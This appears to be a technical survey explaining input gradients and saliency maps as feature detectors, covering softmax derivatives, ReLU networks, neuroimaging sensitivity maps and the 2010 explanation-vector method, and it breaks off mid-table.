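# Gradients of Class Scores with Respect to the Input as Feature Detectors, from Kernel Classifiers to Deep Networks

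## What the gradient of a class score is, and what it might show

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class, such as "dog" or "ship". The gradient of a class score with respect to the input is the list of that score's derivatives, one for each number in the picture. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To find out what a trained classifier responds to, people compute the gradient, arrange it in the shape of the picture, and read the large entries as the features that matter. Researchers did this with small neural networks and with classifiers of brain scans before *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to a deep network trained on photographs.

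Calculating the gradient of a class score takes little computation, and the calculus is undisputed. It is much less clear what the resulting picture is evidence of, and much of the disagreement comes from people wanting to learn different things from the same gradients.

### Scores, probabilities and derivatives

The input x has coordinates x1, x2, ..., xn. In a colour photograph, each coordinate is the red, green or blue value of one pixel. For each class c, the classifier computes a class score S_c(x), also called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k), where the sum runs over all classes, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

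The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a class score (or of a class probability) with respect to each coordinate, taken at one particular input. A saliency map is an image made from that vector, with the brightness of each pixel showing the size of the derivative there. For colour pictures Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels, which throws the sign away. ("Saliency" is also the name for models of human visual attention, which predict where people look in a scene and are a different thing.)

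It makes a difference whether one differentiates the score or the probability. A class probability goes up when the class's own score rises, but also when the scores of its rivals fall. With only two classes, the derivative of the softmax works out as

∇P_1 = P_1 · P_2 · (∇S_1 − ∇S_2).

So the gradient of the probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the other. It also shrinks when the classifier is confident. At P_1 = 0.99, for example, the factor in front is about 0.01. Because of this mixing, Simonyan and colleagues used scores for a related task, generating an artificial image that maximises a class's score. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less striking.

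A class's score and its probability are easy to confuse. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, computes the gradient of the class score but interprets a positive entry as meaning that raising the pixel value would raise the class probability. This does not follow, because brightening a pixel might raise the "dog" score a little and the "wolf" score a lot, which can lower the probability of "dog".

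A color photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 coordinates. Estimating the derivatives by changing one coordinate at a time and rerunning the classifier would take 120,000 extra runs, whereas backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass. The computer first runs the classifier forward and stores every intermediate value. It then works back from the score, computing the derivative of the score with respect to each intermediate value. At each step, it multiplies the derivative already found one step later by the derivative of the operation in between, and adds up the results where a value feeds several later operations. The derivatives it computes at the input form the input gradient.

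The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that the backward method takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. In its timing test on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, while nudging took nearly 29 times as long as evaluating it. Training a network uses the same procedure to get derivatives with respect to the weights. For an input gradient, the weights stay fixed and the chain of derivatives continues down to the pixels.

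### From a linear score to a ReLU network

A linear classifier is the easiest to differentiate. Its score is S(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The derivative with respect to x_i is w_i at every input, so the gradient is the weight vector. Simonyan and colleagues start from this case and say that the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel.

Treating the inputs with the largest gradients as the most important is reasonable, but it is an interpretation that goes beyond the calculus. Take S = 3·x1 + x2 at the input (0, 5). The gradient is (3, 1), yet the whole score of 5 comes from x2, because x1 is zero. Whether x1 is "more important" depends on whether one is asking what would change the score or what produced it. These questions can have different answers even for a linear model, which is about as transparent as a model can be.

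Many deep networks are piecewise linear. Their usual building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, relu(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values below it and applies relu to each sum. For a given input, each unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off. As long as no unit switches as the input changes, an on unit multiplies its sum by 1 and an off unit multiplies it by 0. The network then computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which reduce to a single weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

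Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the function is linear. Each region corresponds to a pattern of active units, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N regions. The true number can be far smaller. For a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units, their formula gives at most 211 regions, while the general bound is about a million. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) adds the small caveat that neighbouring patterns sometimes share one linear function, for example where a whole layer outputs zero. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) extends the piecewise linear property beyond plain layered networks to convolutional and residual networks, and to layers that pool values by maximum or average.

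Inside a region, the score is exactly w·x + b, where x is the picture, w is the input gradient, and w and b are constant throughout the region. Simonyan and colleagues had introduced the gradient as the slope of a first-order Taylor approximation to the score, good near the chosen picture. For a ReLU network, this approximation is exact until the input leaves the region. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) prove this for a broad range of piecewise-linear networks and call w the template for the class. For networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid, the linear formula remains an approximation.

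This is the sense in which one can call an input gradient a local feature detector. Within its region, moving the picture along the template raises the score, and moving it at right angles to the template does nothing. Another region has its own template. (Whether a template looks like the thing it detects is a further matter, because a filter can differ from the pattern it picks out.)

The gradient matches changes in the score exactly, but only until the first unit switches, and in a network with many thousands of units that may be a very small step. It also leaves out the constant, which can matter a great deal. When Balestriero and Baraniuk kept a convolutional network's templates but dropped its constants, test accuracy fell from 80.6% to 34.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 99.5% to 81.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

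Those networks had bias terms and batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of intermediate values. When the same researchers trained a network without either, the templates alone reached 76.0% on CIFAR-10. So templates can do nearly all of the classification when the network has no other terms to use. In the normally trained network, much of the decision depended on a term that saliency maps do not show.

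### A network with three inputs

A very small network makes all this easy to check by hand. Let

f(x) = 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1) − relu(x3).

It has two hidden units. Call them A = relu(x1 + x2 − 1) and B = relu(x3).

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Unit A | Unit B | Score | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0.5, −0.2) | on, 0.5 | off | 1 | (2, 2, 0) |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) | off | on, 0.6 | −0.6 | (0, 0, −1) |
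| (0.3, 0.4, −0.2) | off | off | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The backward pass at (1, 0.5, −0.2) goes as follows. The score depends on A with derivative 2 and on B with derivative −1. Unit A is on, so the 2 passes through to the sum inside it, and from there to x1 and x2, which each enter the sum with weight 1. Unit B is off, so the −1 meets a factor of zero and x3 gets nothing. The region's full formula is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, and the −2 at the end is the constant that the gradient omits. (There is a fourth region, with both units on, where the gradient is (2, 2, −1).)

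The gradient correctly predicts how the score responds to small changes in the input, but it can be badly off for large ones. Raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 raises the score from 1 to 1.2, which matches the derivative of 2. If x1 instead drops from 1 to 0, the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 2, to −1, but the actual score is 0 because unit A switches off on the way.

An input can also matter to the score when its derivative is zero. At (1, 0.5, −0.2) the derivative with respect to x3 is zero, but if x3 were 0.6 the score would be 0.4 instead of 1, so the low value of x3 is arguably part of why the score is so high. At (0.3, 0.4, −0.2) every derivative is zero, yet raising x1 by 0.4 would lift the score to 0.2. A zero derivative means that the score is flat nearby, which can have several causes. One is saturation, in which an input has already changed the score and further small changes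 to it have no effect.

### What "feature" means

The phrase "feature detector" would be clearer if "feature" had one meaning. In this literature it has at least three.

The word "feature" can mean an input coordinate. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use it this way in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. Their i-th feature is x_i, and an attribution is a vector with one number for each feature. In a photograph, a feature in this sense is one pixel value, which means almost nothing to a person on its own.

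"Feature" can also mean a pattern in the data, such as a curve, a dog's ear or a cheerful tone in a piece of text. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, it commonly means something the model computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a model's internal activations whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on it. Usage varies even within this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to single neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits.

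*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the confusion to a distinction from philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation (the internal signal) and its content (the outside thing the signal stands for). Some definitions deliberately combine the two. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), for example, defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a particular layer encodes.

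In the small network, "feature" could mean the coordinate x1, the pattern "x1 and x2 add up to more than 1", or unit A, which the model computes. An input gradient involves all three, which is probably why the meanings are easy to confuse. It has one entry per coordinate, its entries together form a template for a pattern, and it is the derivative of a quantity inside the model. A bright patch on a saliency map marks coordinates, and further argument is needed to link it to a pattern or to something the model computes.

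### Three claims a gradient might support

Suppose a saliency map for "dog" is bright around the animal's ear. Someone might conclude that the score is sensitive to those pixels, that those pixels were responsible for the score, or that the network has learned to recognise dogs by their ears.

A derivative measures sensitivity, so the claim is true by definition for small changes to one coordinate at a time at this one picture. Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient-based methods compute associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That seems too strong for the plain gradient, which measures the exact effect of a small intervention on the model's input. The warning does apply to the world the picture shows, where one cannot change the shape of an ear without also changing other pixels.

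The dispute is over responsibility and learning.

The derivative can highlight pixels that are not responsible for the score the picture actually got. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity heatmap marks the pixels that would make the image look more or less like a rooster if they changed. The flowers are not evidence of a rooster, but the heatmap marks them because changing them in the right way would reconstruct the hidden part of the bird.

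Judging how responsible each input variable is for the score also requires something to compare the input with, which the gradient does not provide. In the small network at (1, 0.5, −0.2), setting either x1 or x2 to zero reduces the score from 1 to 0, so by that test each is responsible for all of it. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). A standard method that compares the input with a reference point splits the credit equally when the reference is (0, 0) and gives all of it to x2 when the reference is (1, 0), while the gradient is (1, 1) in both cases.

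The claim about what the network has learned is the broadest, because it covers inputs other than the one where the gradient was computed. Claims about a network's internal features can also go further than the evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts such claims into six levels. The lowest is that the information is present in a layer, and the highest is an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. The paper also notes that finding a direction in a network does not establish how the network uses it.

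An input gradient from a single picture reveals even less. The gradient (2, 2, 0) alone would not show that x3 ever matters, and (0, 0, −1) alone would not show that x1 and x2 do. Gradients from many inputs would reveal both units. Even then, none of the gradient vectors would contain the threshold in unit A, the requirement that x1 and x2 add up to more than 1. One could recover it only by finding where in the input space the gradient changes.

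## Sensitivity maps for small neural networks and brain-scan classifiers

By the early 1990s, engineers were computing input gradients over whole training sets to find which inputs a network could do without. Brain-imaging researchers later used related quantities to map which parts of the brain a model relied on. Some of these methods differentiate the network's output, others its training error or the logarithm of a class probability, so the meaning of a bright spot on a map depends on the method.

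### Choosing which inputs to discard

Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describes a project to predict the electrical properties of transistors from measurements made earlier in their fabrication. The report includes a paper that Zurada wrote with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete on finding and deleting unnecessary inputs. Their network has one hidden layer, and they define the sensitivity of output o_k to input x_i as the derivative ∂o_k/∂x_i. For all inputs and outputs at once, the chain rule gives the matrix

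S = O′ · W · Y′ · V.

Here V holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and W the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. Y′ and O′ are diagonal matrices with the slopes of the hidden and output units. The weights stay fixed after training, but the slopes depend on the input, so every training example has its own S.

To measure how much an input matters across the whole training set, Zurada and his co-authors proposed combining these matrices by taking the mean-square average, the average of the absolute values, or the maximum. They avoided the plain average because positive and negative derivatives can cancel. Taking the maximum keeps an input that matters in only a few examples from being overlooked, but a few noisy examples can also inflate the result.

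A derivative also depends on units. The derivative with respect to a length is a thousand times smaller when the length is recorded in millimetres rather than metres. They therefore rescaled each sensitivity by the ranges of the input and the output. They then ranked the inputs by their largest sensitivity to any output, found the widest gap between consecutive values, deleted the inputs below it and retrained the network.

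In their first test the network had four inputs and two outputs. The first output depended on x1 and x2, the second on x2 and x3, and neither on x4. After training on 81 examples, x4 was the only input with low sensitivities for both outputs. With x4 removed, a smaller network reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When they deleted one of the other inputs instead, the mean squared error stayed near 0.25, against a target of 0.001.

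The second test, with 20 inputs and noisier data, was less successful. Two inputs with a real but weak influence on the outputs ranked below some inputs with none. The authors accepted losing these two because the network could still reach its target error without them. That is reasonable for pruning, but the mistake would be more serious for someone who wanted to learn which inputs the outputs depend on.

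All this concerned networks with continuous outputs. The paper leaves classifiers to later work.

### Saliency as a rise in training cost

The name "saliency map" was in use for neural networks by 1995. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (1995), Mørch, Kjems and colleagues defined the saliency of an input as the change in training loss from removing that input, rather than as the gradient of a class score. They took the word "saliency" from *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 paper by Le Cun, Denker and Solla on deciding which weights of a network to delete.

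Their inputs were positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which measure brain activity indirectly and consist of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Because they had far more voxels than scans, they subtracted the average scan from each scan, expressed the difference as a combination of a small set of basis patterns, and gave the network only the amount of each pattern. At most 64 patterns are needed to represent the 64 training scans exactly. To remove a voxel, they set its entry in every pattern to zero, which in effect fixes it at its average value.

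By the definition, one should then retrain the network and see how much the cost has risen. Doing this for every voxel would take tens of thousands of retrainings, so Mørch and colleagues approximated the rise with a Taylor series:

1. The cost depends on the basis patterns and on the network's weights, so they expanded it to second order in both.
2. In a fully trained network the cost is flat with respect to the weights, and the first-order term for retraining vanishes.
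3. Nearby voxels carry similar signals, so losing one of I voxels should shift the best weights by only about 1/I. On this argument they dropped all the other terms that involve retraining.
4. A first-order and a second-order term in the voxel's own removal remained, and both are cheap to compute.

One can rewrite the first-order term using the input gradient. Let F be the network's output, x_n the n-th scan and e_n the error on it, meaning the correct value minus the output. For voxel i the term is proportional to

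Σ_n e_n · x_{n,i} · ∂F(x_n)/∂x_i.

The expression includes the derivative of the output, but multiplied by the voxel's value and by the remaining error. If the network fitted every training scan exactly, the expression would be zero at every voxel, even those that strongly affected the output. Computing it also requires the correct answers. The gradient of a class score can be computed without them and does not become zero just because the errors do.

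They tried the method on two sets of 64 scans, each from eight people scanned eight times. In the first study, the subjects made rapid eye movements at eight different rates, and the network had to predict the rate, so it was a regression model rather than a classifier. Masking left 34,863 active voxels. The largest cluster of salient voxels was in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, and the result agreed with what two other methods had found in the same data.

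In the second study, the network classified scans by whether the subject was resting or doing a finger-movement task. This time the salient area was the primary sensory-motor cortex, as one would expect.

For the eye-movement network, they also compared the approximations with a directly computed rise in cost. The maps looked almost identical on three slices of the brain, and the second-order term made no visible difference. When they repeated the modelling on one slice at nine resolutions, the approximation error fell as the number of voxels grew.

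However, they had also computed the reference map without retraining. The comparison therefore supports stopping the series at the first-order term, but it does not test whether retraining can be ignored. That assumption still depends on the 1/I argument.

### Averages with and without a sign

Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *The quantitative evaluation of functional neuroimaging experiments*, went back to differentiating what the model computes. They presented the "sensitivity map" as a general way to extract activation maps from statistical models, and it no longer involved removing anything. Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues (2012), in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, later wrote out two versions. For a function f and N scans, the signed map gives voxel i the value

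s_i = (1/N) Σ_n ∂f(x_n)/∂x_i,

and the squared map gives it

s_i = (1/N) Σ_n (∂f(x_n)/∂x_i)².

Kjems and colleagues used the squared map only. Their f was the logarithm of the probability of a scan's own class, and they averaged first within each class and then over the classes. (The squared map is also the diagonal of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that later researchers used to describe what networks learn.)

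The logarithm affects how much each scan counts. *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, 2010) derives the squared map for logistic regression, a two-class model that turns a single score into a probability σ, by averaging over both possible labels as well as over scans. Each squared derivative of the score then gets the weight σ(1 − σ), the same factor that shrinks the gradient of a two-class probability when the classifier is confident. A scan on which the model is undecided counts about 25 times as much as one that it classifies at 0.99, if the score is equally steep at both. The map therefore mostly describes the model near its decision boundary, which may not be where typical members of a class lie.

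Squaring prevents the cancellation that Zurada and his co-authors had warned of, and a simulation from the same 2010 work shows how severe that cancellation can be. Two brain regions, A and C, each take the value +1 or −1. The brain state t is also +1 or −1, and C = A·t. Neither region alone carries any information about t, but their product A·C equals t. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the state depends on whether the two regions agree. With added noise, a nonlinear classifier reached 90% accuracy and a linear one 50%, which is chance level.

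Suppose a classifier had learned the score A·C perfectly. Its derivative with respect to A is C, which is +1 for half the scans and −1 for the other half. The signed average is therefore zero even though region A is essential to the classification, whereas the average of the squares is 1.

Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so the map shows that a region matters but not whether more activity there makes a class more or less likely.

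### An XOR task in the visual cortex

Rasmussen and colleagues tried to keep the sign of the gradient in their 2012 experiment. Six people in a functional MRI scanner saw a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, the right half, both or neither. Each scan had 75,257 voxels. The classifier was a kernel method, which scores a new scan by its similarity to the training scans. Because the similarity measure was nonlinear, there was no single weight per voxel to look at. The lack of a simple way to visualise such models had held back their use in brain imaging.

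Signed maps worked well when the four conditions were treated as four classes. The right visual cortex responds to what a person sees on the left, and the map for changing a "neither" scan into a "left" scan showed an increase in signal mainly there. The map for changing "right" into "left" showed a decrease in the left visual cortex and an increase in the right.

The researchers then merged the conditions into two classes, "left or right" and "neither or both", so the classifier had to detect whether activity differed between the two sides of the visual cortex. In a "left" scan, the right visual cortex is active. Raising activity in the left visual cortex moves the scan towards "both", so the derivative there is positive. In a "right" scan, the left visual cortex is active, and raising its activity further moves the scan away from "neither", so the derivative there is negative. The two conditions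 therefore have gradients that point in opposite directions, even though they belong to the same class.

To test how stable the maps were, they trained models on separate halves of the subjects and correlated the resulting maps. A correlation of 1 would mean that both halves gave the same map.

| Type of map | Four classes | Two merged classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared, over all scans | 0.81 | 0.81 |
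| Squared, for one class | not reported | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Signed, for one class | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Signed, after clustering | not needed | 0.53 to 0.61 |

When the classes were merged, the signed maps lost most of their reproducibility, while the overall squared map lost none. This was presumably because positive and negative values cancelled in the signed maps. A map consisting mostly of what remained after cancellation would be expected to vary from one group of subjects to the next.

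To fix this, they grouped the scans before averaging. They joined each scan and its gradient into one vector, reduced these vectors to two dimensions and fitted a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Using cross-validation, they chose two clusters for each class. They then computed a signed map for each cluster, weighting each gradient by the probability that its scan belonged to that cluster.

The clustering procedure did not use the scans' original condition labels, but it largely recovered the conditions. In one cluster, "right" scans had an average weight of 0.9857 and "left" scans 0.0038. The resulting maps also resembled those from the four-class task.

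This result is good evidence that a signed average can hide structure in the individual gradients. It is weaker evidence that clustering will work elsewhere, because the researchers had built two conditions into each class and so knew what a correct answer looked like. They called the experiment a proof of concept. The clustered maps were also still less reproducible than the squared ones.

### One direction for each example

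One can keep a separate map for every example instead of averaging. Golland (2001) had proposed something close to this a decade earlier in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*. At each input, the discriminative direction moves the input towards the other class while minimizing changes that are irrelevant to the classifier. If one measures change by ordinary distance, for a very small step this is the direction of the gradient or its opposite, depending on the target class, because no other direction changes the score as much over the same distance.

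Golland's original application was shape analysis. *Detection and Analysis of Statistical Differences in Anatomical Shape* (Golland, Grimson and colleagues, 2005) examines how anatomy differs between groups, such as patients and healthy people. A direction computed at one person's anatomy can be read as a deformation, showing how that shape would have to change to move the classifier's output toward the other group. Explanation vectors, which Baehrens and colleagues proposed in 2010, are also local and signed.

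### Maps of a model, read as maps of the brain

Most of these researchers used classifiers to learn about the brain. Mørch and colleagues wanted to understand the processes that generate the data, and in a later thesis, *A Multivariate Approach to Functional Neuro Modeling* (1998), Mørch described the task as modelling the link between brain and behaviour. Rasmussen and colleagues (2010) also aimed to locate the information in the brain that distinguishes one mental state from another.

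Brain mapping relies more heavily on the gradient than Zurada and his co-authors did. They could delete an input, retrain the network and see whether it still worked. Researchers usually have no such test for a brain map, so they judge it by its agreement with known anatomy and other methods, and by its reproducibility.

High accuracy does not guarantee a reproducible map. The 2010 work also compared three classifiers that distinguished left-hand from right-hand finger tapping in eight subjects. All three were right at least 98% of the time. The maps from logistic regression and a support vector machine had reproducibilities of 0.89 and 0.86, but those from a relevance vector machine, which on average based its decisions on only three training scans, reached just 0.44. A conclusion about the brain drawn from one of these maps therefore depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Even a perfectly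 reproducible map would be open to the later objection that a classifier can give weight to a voxel that carries no signal from the task.

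## Explanation vectors for any classifier: the proposal of 2010

A sensitivity map gives each input one number for a whole dataset. But the inputs that matter can differ from point to point, and an average over thousands of molecules gives little help to a chemist who asks why a model flagged one of them as dangerous. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed explaining each data point separately by taking the gradient of a class probability at that point, which they called the explanation vector. They also wanted a version for every kind of classifier, including those with no probability to differentiate.

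### The triangle

The first example is a set of points in a square. Points inside a right-angled triangle form one class, and those around it form the other. Two sides of the triangle are parallel to the axes. Feature selection, which looks for the inputs that make a classifier accurate overall, correctly rates both coordinates as equally important for the dataset. But a single ranking cannot show how their importance varies from point to point. Near the vertical side, the class depends almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and near the horizontal side, almost entirely on the vertical one. Both coordinates matter along the sloping side and at the corners.

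Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, later made the same complaint about automatic relevance determination, which fits one importance weight per input feature during training. The weights are the same for every input, which is a clear limitation for images.

Baehrens and colleagues overstated the gap in earlier work by claiming that decision trees were the only existing method that could explain single predictions. Golland's discriminative direction, which they do not cite, had given one direction per example in 2001. Their own review also describes methods from 2008 that leave out some of an example's inputs and record how the prediction changes. They had a better case that explanation vectors differed from earlier methods by working directly on continuous inputs and covering changes to any weighted combination of inputs.

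### Two definitions

The general definition starts from the Bayes classifier g*, the ideal classifier that always picks the class with the highest true probability. If Y is the true class and x0 the data point, the explanation vector is

ζ(x0) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x0) | X = x), taken at x = x0.

The explanation vector is the gradient of the probability that the point belongs to any class other than the predicted one. A positive entry means that raising that input makes the predicted class less likely. With three or more classes, the vector does not show which other class becomes more likely.

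For two classes they used a simpler definition, based on the probability p(x) that a trained model gives to the positive class:

η(x0) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x0.

The two definitions agree in sign for a point that the model puts in the negative class, but have opposite signs for a point it puts in the positive class, because the probability of "any other class" is then 1 − p.

A bigger difference is that ζ describes the true distribution of the data, which is unknown, while η describes a model. Baehrens and colleagues noted that their computed gradients explain the model, whether or not it is right. The linear model they fitted to the triangle data could not separate the classes, and its explanation vectors reflected that failure.

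### The gradient of a Gaussian process classifier

A Gaussian process classifier has a probability that one can differentiate by hand. It scores an input x by its similarity to the training examples x_i,

f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i),

where k is the similarity function, or kernel, and α_i is a weight learned for each example. The model also has a variance v(x), which measures how uncertain the score is. *Gaussian Processes* (2015), a short introduction to the method, gives the class probability as

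p = Φ(u), with u = f / √(1 + v),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Uncertainty therefore pulls the probability towards 0.5. Baehrens and colleagues wrote the same formula with the complementary error function. For classification, f and v have no exact solution, so they used a standard approximation called expectation propagation.

The chain rule then gives

∇p = φ(u) · [ ∇f / √(1 + v) − f · ∇v / (2(1 + v)^(3/2)) ],

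where φ is the normal density. They used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−w‖x − x′‖²), for which the j-th derivative of the score is

∂f/∂x_j = 2w Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i)(x_i,j − x_j).

Each training example contributes an arrow at x that points towards the example if its weight is positive and away from it if its weight is negative. Examples far from x contribute almost nothing, so the explanation is local.

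The derivative of the variance is also available in closed form. Let k* be the list of similarities between x and the training examples, K the matrix of similarities among the training examples, and D a diagonal matrix that comes out of the approximation. The variance is k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + D)⁻¹k*. For an RBF kernel k(x, x) is always 1, so only the other term changes with x:

∂v/∂x_j = −2 k*ᵀ(K + D)⁻¹ ∂k*/∂x_j.

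Because of the variance term, an explanation vector reflects the model's certainty as well as the features of a class. Where the model favours the positive class, f is positive, and part of the vector points towards regions where the model is more certain, usually those with more training data.

The vector is short when the model is confident, as is the gradient of a softmax probability. At a probability of 0.99, the factor φ(u) is about a fifteenth of its value at 0.5, so one cannot compare the lengths of two explanation vectors without knowing how confident the model was at each point.

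A Gaussian process describes a distribution of functions that fit the data, but the 2010 method reduces it to one vector per point. Seitz obtained a distribution over explanations by using the derivative of a Gaussian process, which is also a Gaussian process, although classifiers require further approximation. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) derives exact attributions with their uncertainty for regression models.

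### When the raw score points the wrong way

A support vector machine (SVM) also computes a weighted sum of similarities, f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x) + b, and predicts a class from the sign of f. Baehrens and colleagues used a one-dimensional example to show why simply differentiating f can go wrong.

Suppose negative examples cluster at the left end of a line and positive examples at the right. With an RBF kernel, f is low at the left cluster and high at the right one. Beyond the right cluster, the similarities approach zero, so f falls back towards the constant b. Its derivative there is negative, as if moving further right were evidence against the positive class. But the probability of the positive class should stay high there, because all the negative examples are on the left.

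The score falls there because the SVM lacks similar examples. An SVM only needs f to have the correct sign, and its training does not make f behave like a probability elsewhere.

A footnote in the 2010 paper mentions that Platt had published a way to convert SVM scores into probabilities in 1999, by fitting a sigmoid curve. This would not change the direction of the gradient, because the gradient of an increasing function of the score f points the same way as the gradient of f and differs only in length.

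### Imitating a classifier from its labels

For classifiers without usable probabilities, they built a second classifier that imitates the original one, g, and differentiated that instead:

1. Run g on the training points and keep only the labels it assigns.
2. Place a Gaussian bump of width σ on every training point.
3. Estimate the probability of a class at x as the share of the total bump height at x that comes from points with that label. This is a Parzen-window classifier.
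4. Choose the σ for which the imitation gives the same labels as g on as many test points as possible.
5. At a point z, take the gradient of the estimated probability of all classes other than g(z).

The classifier g can label any number of extra points, so in principle there is no shortage of data for fitting the model that imitates it. The 2010 paper warns, however, that fitting this model in high dimensions needs care.

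They wrote the resulting vector as a difference between two products of sums. It simplifies to

ζ̂(z) = p_own · p_other · (m_other − m_own) / σ².

Here p_own is the estimated probability of the label g gave to z, and p_other is 1 − p_own. The vector m_own is the average of the training points with that label, weighted toward those nearest z, and m_other is the same weighted average of the remaining points. The explanation vector therefore points from the typical nearby example with the same label to the typical nearby example with a different one, and it shrinks as p_own approaches 1.

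The formula also shows why the width σ matters. If σ is very small, a point well inside a class gets almost no weight from other classes, so p_other is nearly zero, and so is the vector. If σ is very large, all training points count about equally and the two averages become the overall class averages, so the method gives one direction per class rather than one per point.

Baehrens and colleagues found both effects when they imitated an SVM on a two-dimensional toy problem. A width of 0.00069 matched the SVM's labels best but gave zero vectors inside the classes. At 0.1, the vectors inside the classes pointed towards the other class. At 1.0, the vectors pointed in only two directions, and some were wrong. They suggested that the middle width may be more useful, even though it matches the classifier less closely. Users of the method therefore have to decide how close a match to give up to get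 nonzero vectors.

### Flowers and digits

The first test of the imitation used Fisher's data on 150 iris flowers, with four measurements per flower. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, *setosa* and *virginica*, merged into one class. The classifier took a vote among the four nearest training examples, so its output changed in jumps and had no informative gradient. It made 3 mistakes on 100 training flowers and 4 on 50 test flowers. The best imitation had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%.

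Petal length and width together mattered most, but in opposite directions for the two merged species. A *setosa* flower differs from *versicolor* by having smaller petals and a *virginica* flower by having larger ones. A signed average over the merged class would cancel much of this effect, as happened when Rasmussen and colleagues later merged two conditions in their brain scans. This is probably the paper's clearest demonstration of what a vector for each point adds, because anyone can check it against the flowers.

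The second test used handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels. An SVM trained on 100 images to tell twos from eights made no errors on those images and misclassified 5% of 100 test images. The imitation labeled only 2% of the test digits differently from the SVM.

To show what a vector meant, Baehrens and colleagues started from the original digit and took equal steps along the vector towards the other class, without recomputing it on the way. For some twos, the vector marked strokes that an eight has and the two lacks, and adding them produced something like an eight. For others, it also marked ink to remove. One training "two" was really a dash included in the dataset by mistake, and its vector still marked sensible strokes to add and remove.

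Turning eights into twos worked less well. Some eights never became twos, which the researchers attributed to their position deep inside the cloud of other eights. The vectors were also less distinct on test digits than on training digits. The paper shows selected examples and doesn't report how many edited digits the SVM assigned to the other class, so it is unclear how often the editing works.

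It is also unclear how local these vectors are. The imitation used a width of about 10.25, which may be wide enough to give nearly the same vector for every image of a 2. That depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper does not state. The 2% disagreement between the imitation and the original classifier doesn't resolve the question, because comparing labels does not test the direction of a gradient.

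### Chemicals that cause mutations

The most demanding experiment classified chemical compounds by whether they cause mutations in DNA, which drug developers need to rule out early. The labels came from the Ames test, described in TU Berlin's *Data Set Characteristics Version 2*. Bacteria that cannot grow without the nutrient histidine are exposed to a compound, which counts as positive if significantly more of the bacteria mutate back to a form that can. Hansen, Mika and colleagues had published the data in *Benchmark Data Set for in Silico Prediction of Ames Mutagenicity* (2009) and used them to compare Gaussian processes with other learning methods and commercial tools.

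The dataset contained 6,512 compounds, 3,503 of them mutagenic. Baehrens and colleagues described each compound by how often it contained each of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and tested it on the other 4,512. The area under the curve was 84%, meaning the model would rank a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time. Because this classifier outputs class probabilities, they could compute the exact gradient without fitting a second model to imitate it.

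Chemists already knew that some substructures, called toxicophores, tend to make a compound mutagenic, and that others, called detoxicophores, counteract them. The model was not given this information. The derivatives were mostly positive for nine of the ten known toxicophores among the inputs and mostly negative for all five detoxicophores.

The researchers then asked whether someone could have discovered these substructures from the gradients alone. They ranked all 142 inputs by average derivative over the test compounds:

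| Substructures | Result in the ranking of 142 |
| --- | --- |
| Nine of the ten toxicophores | mean rank 19 |
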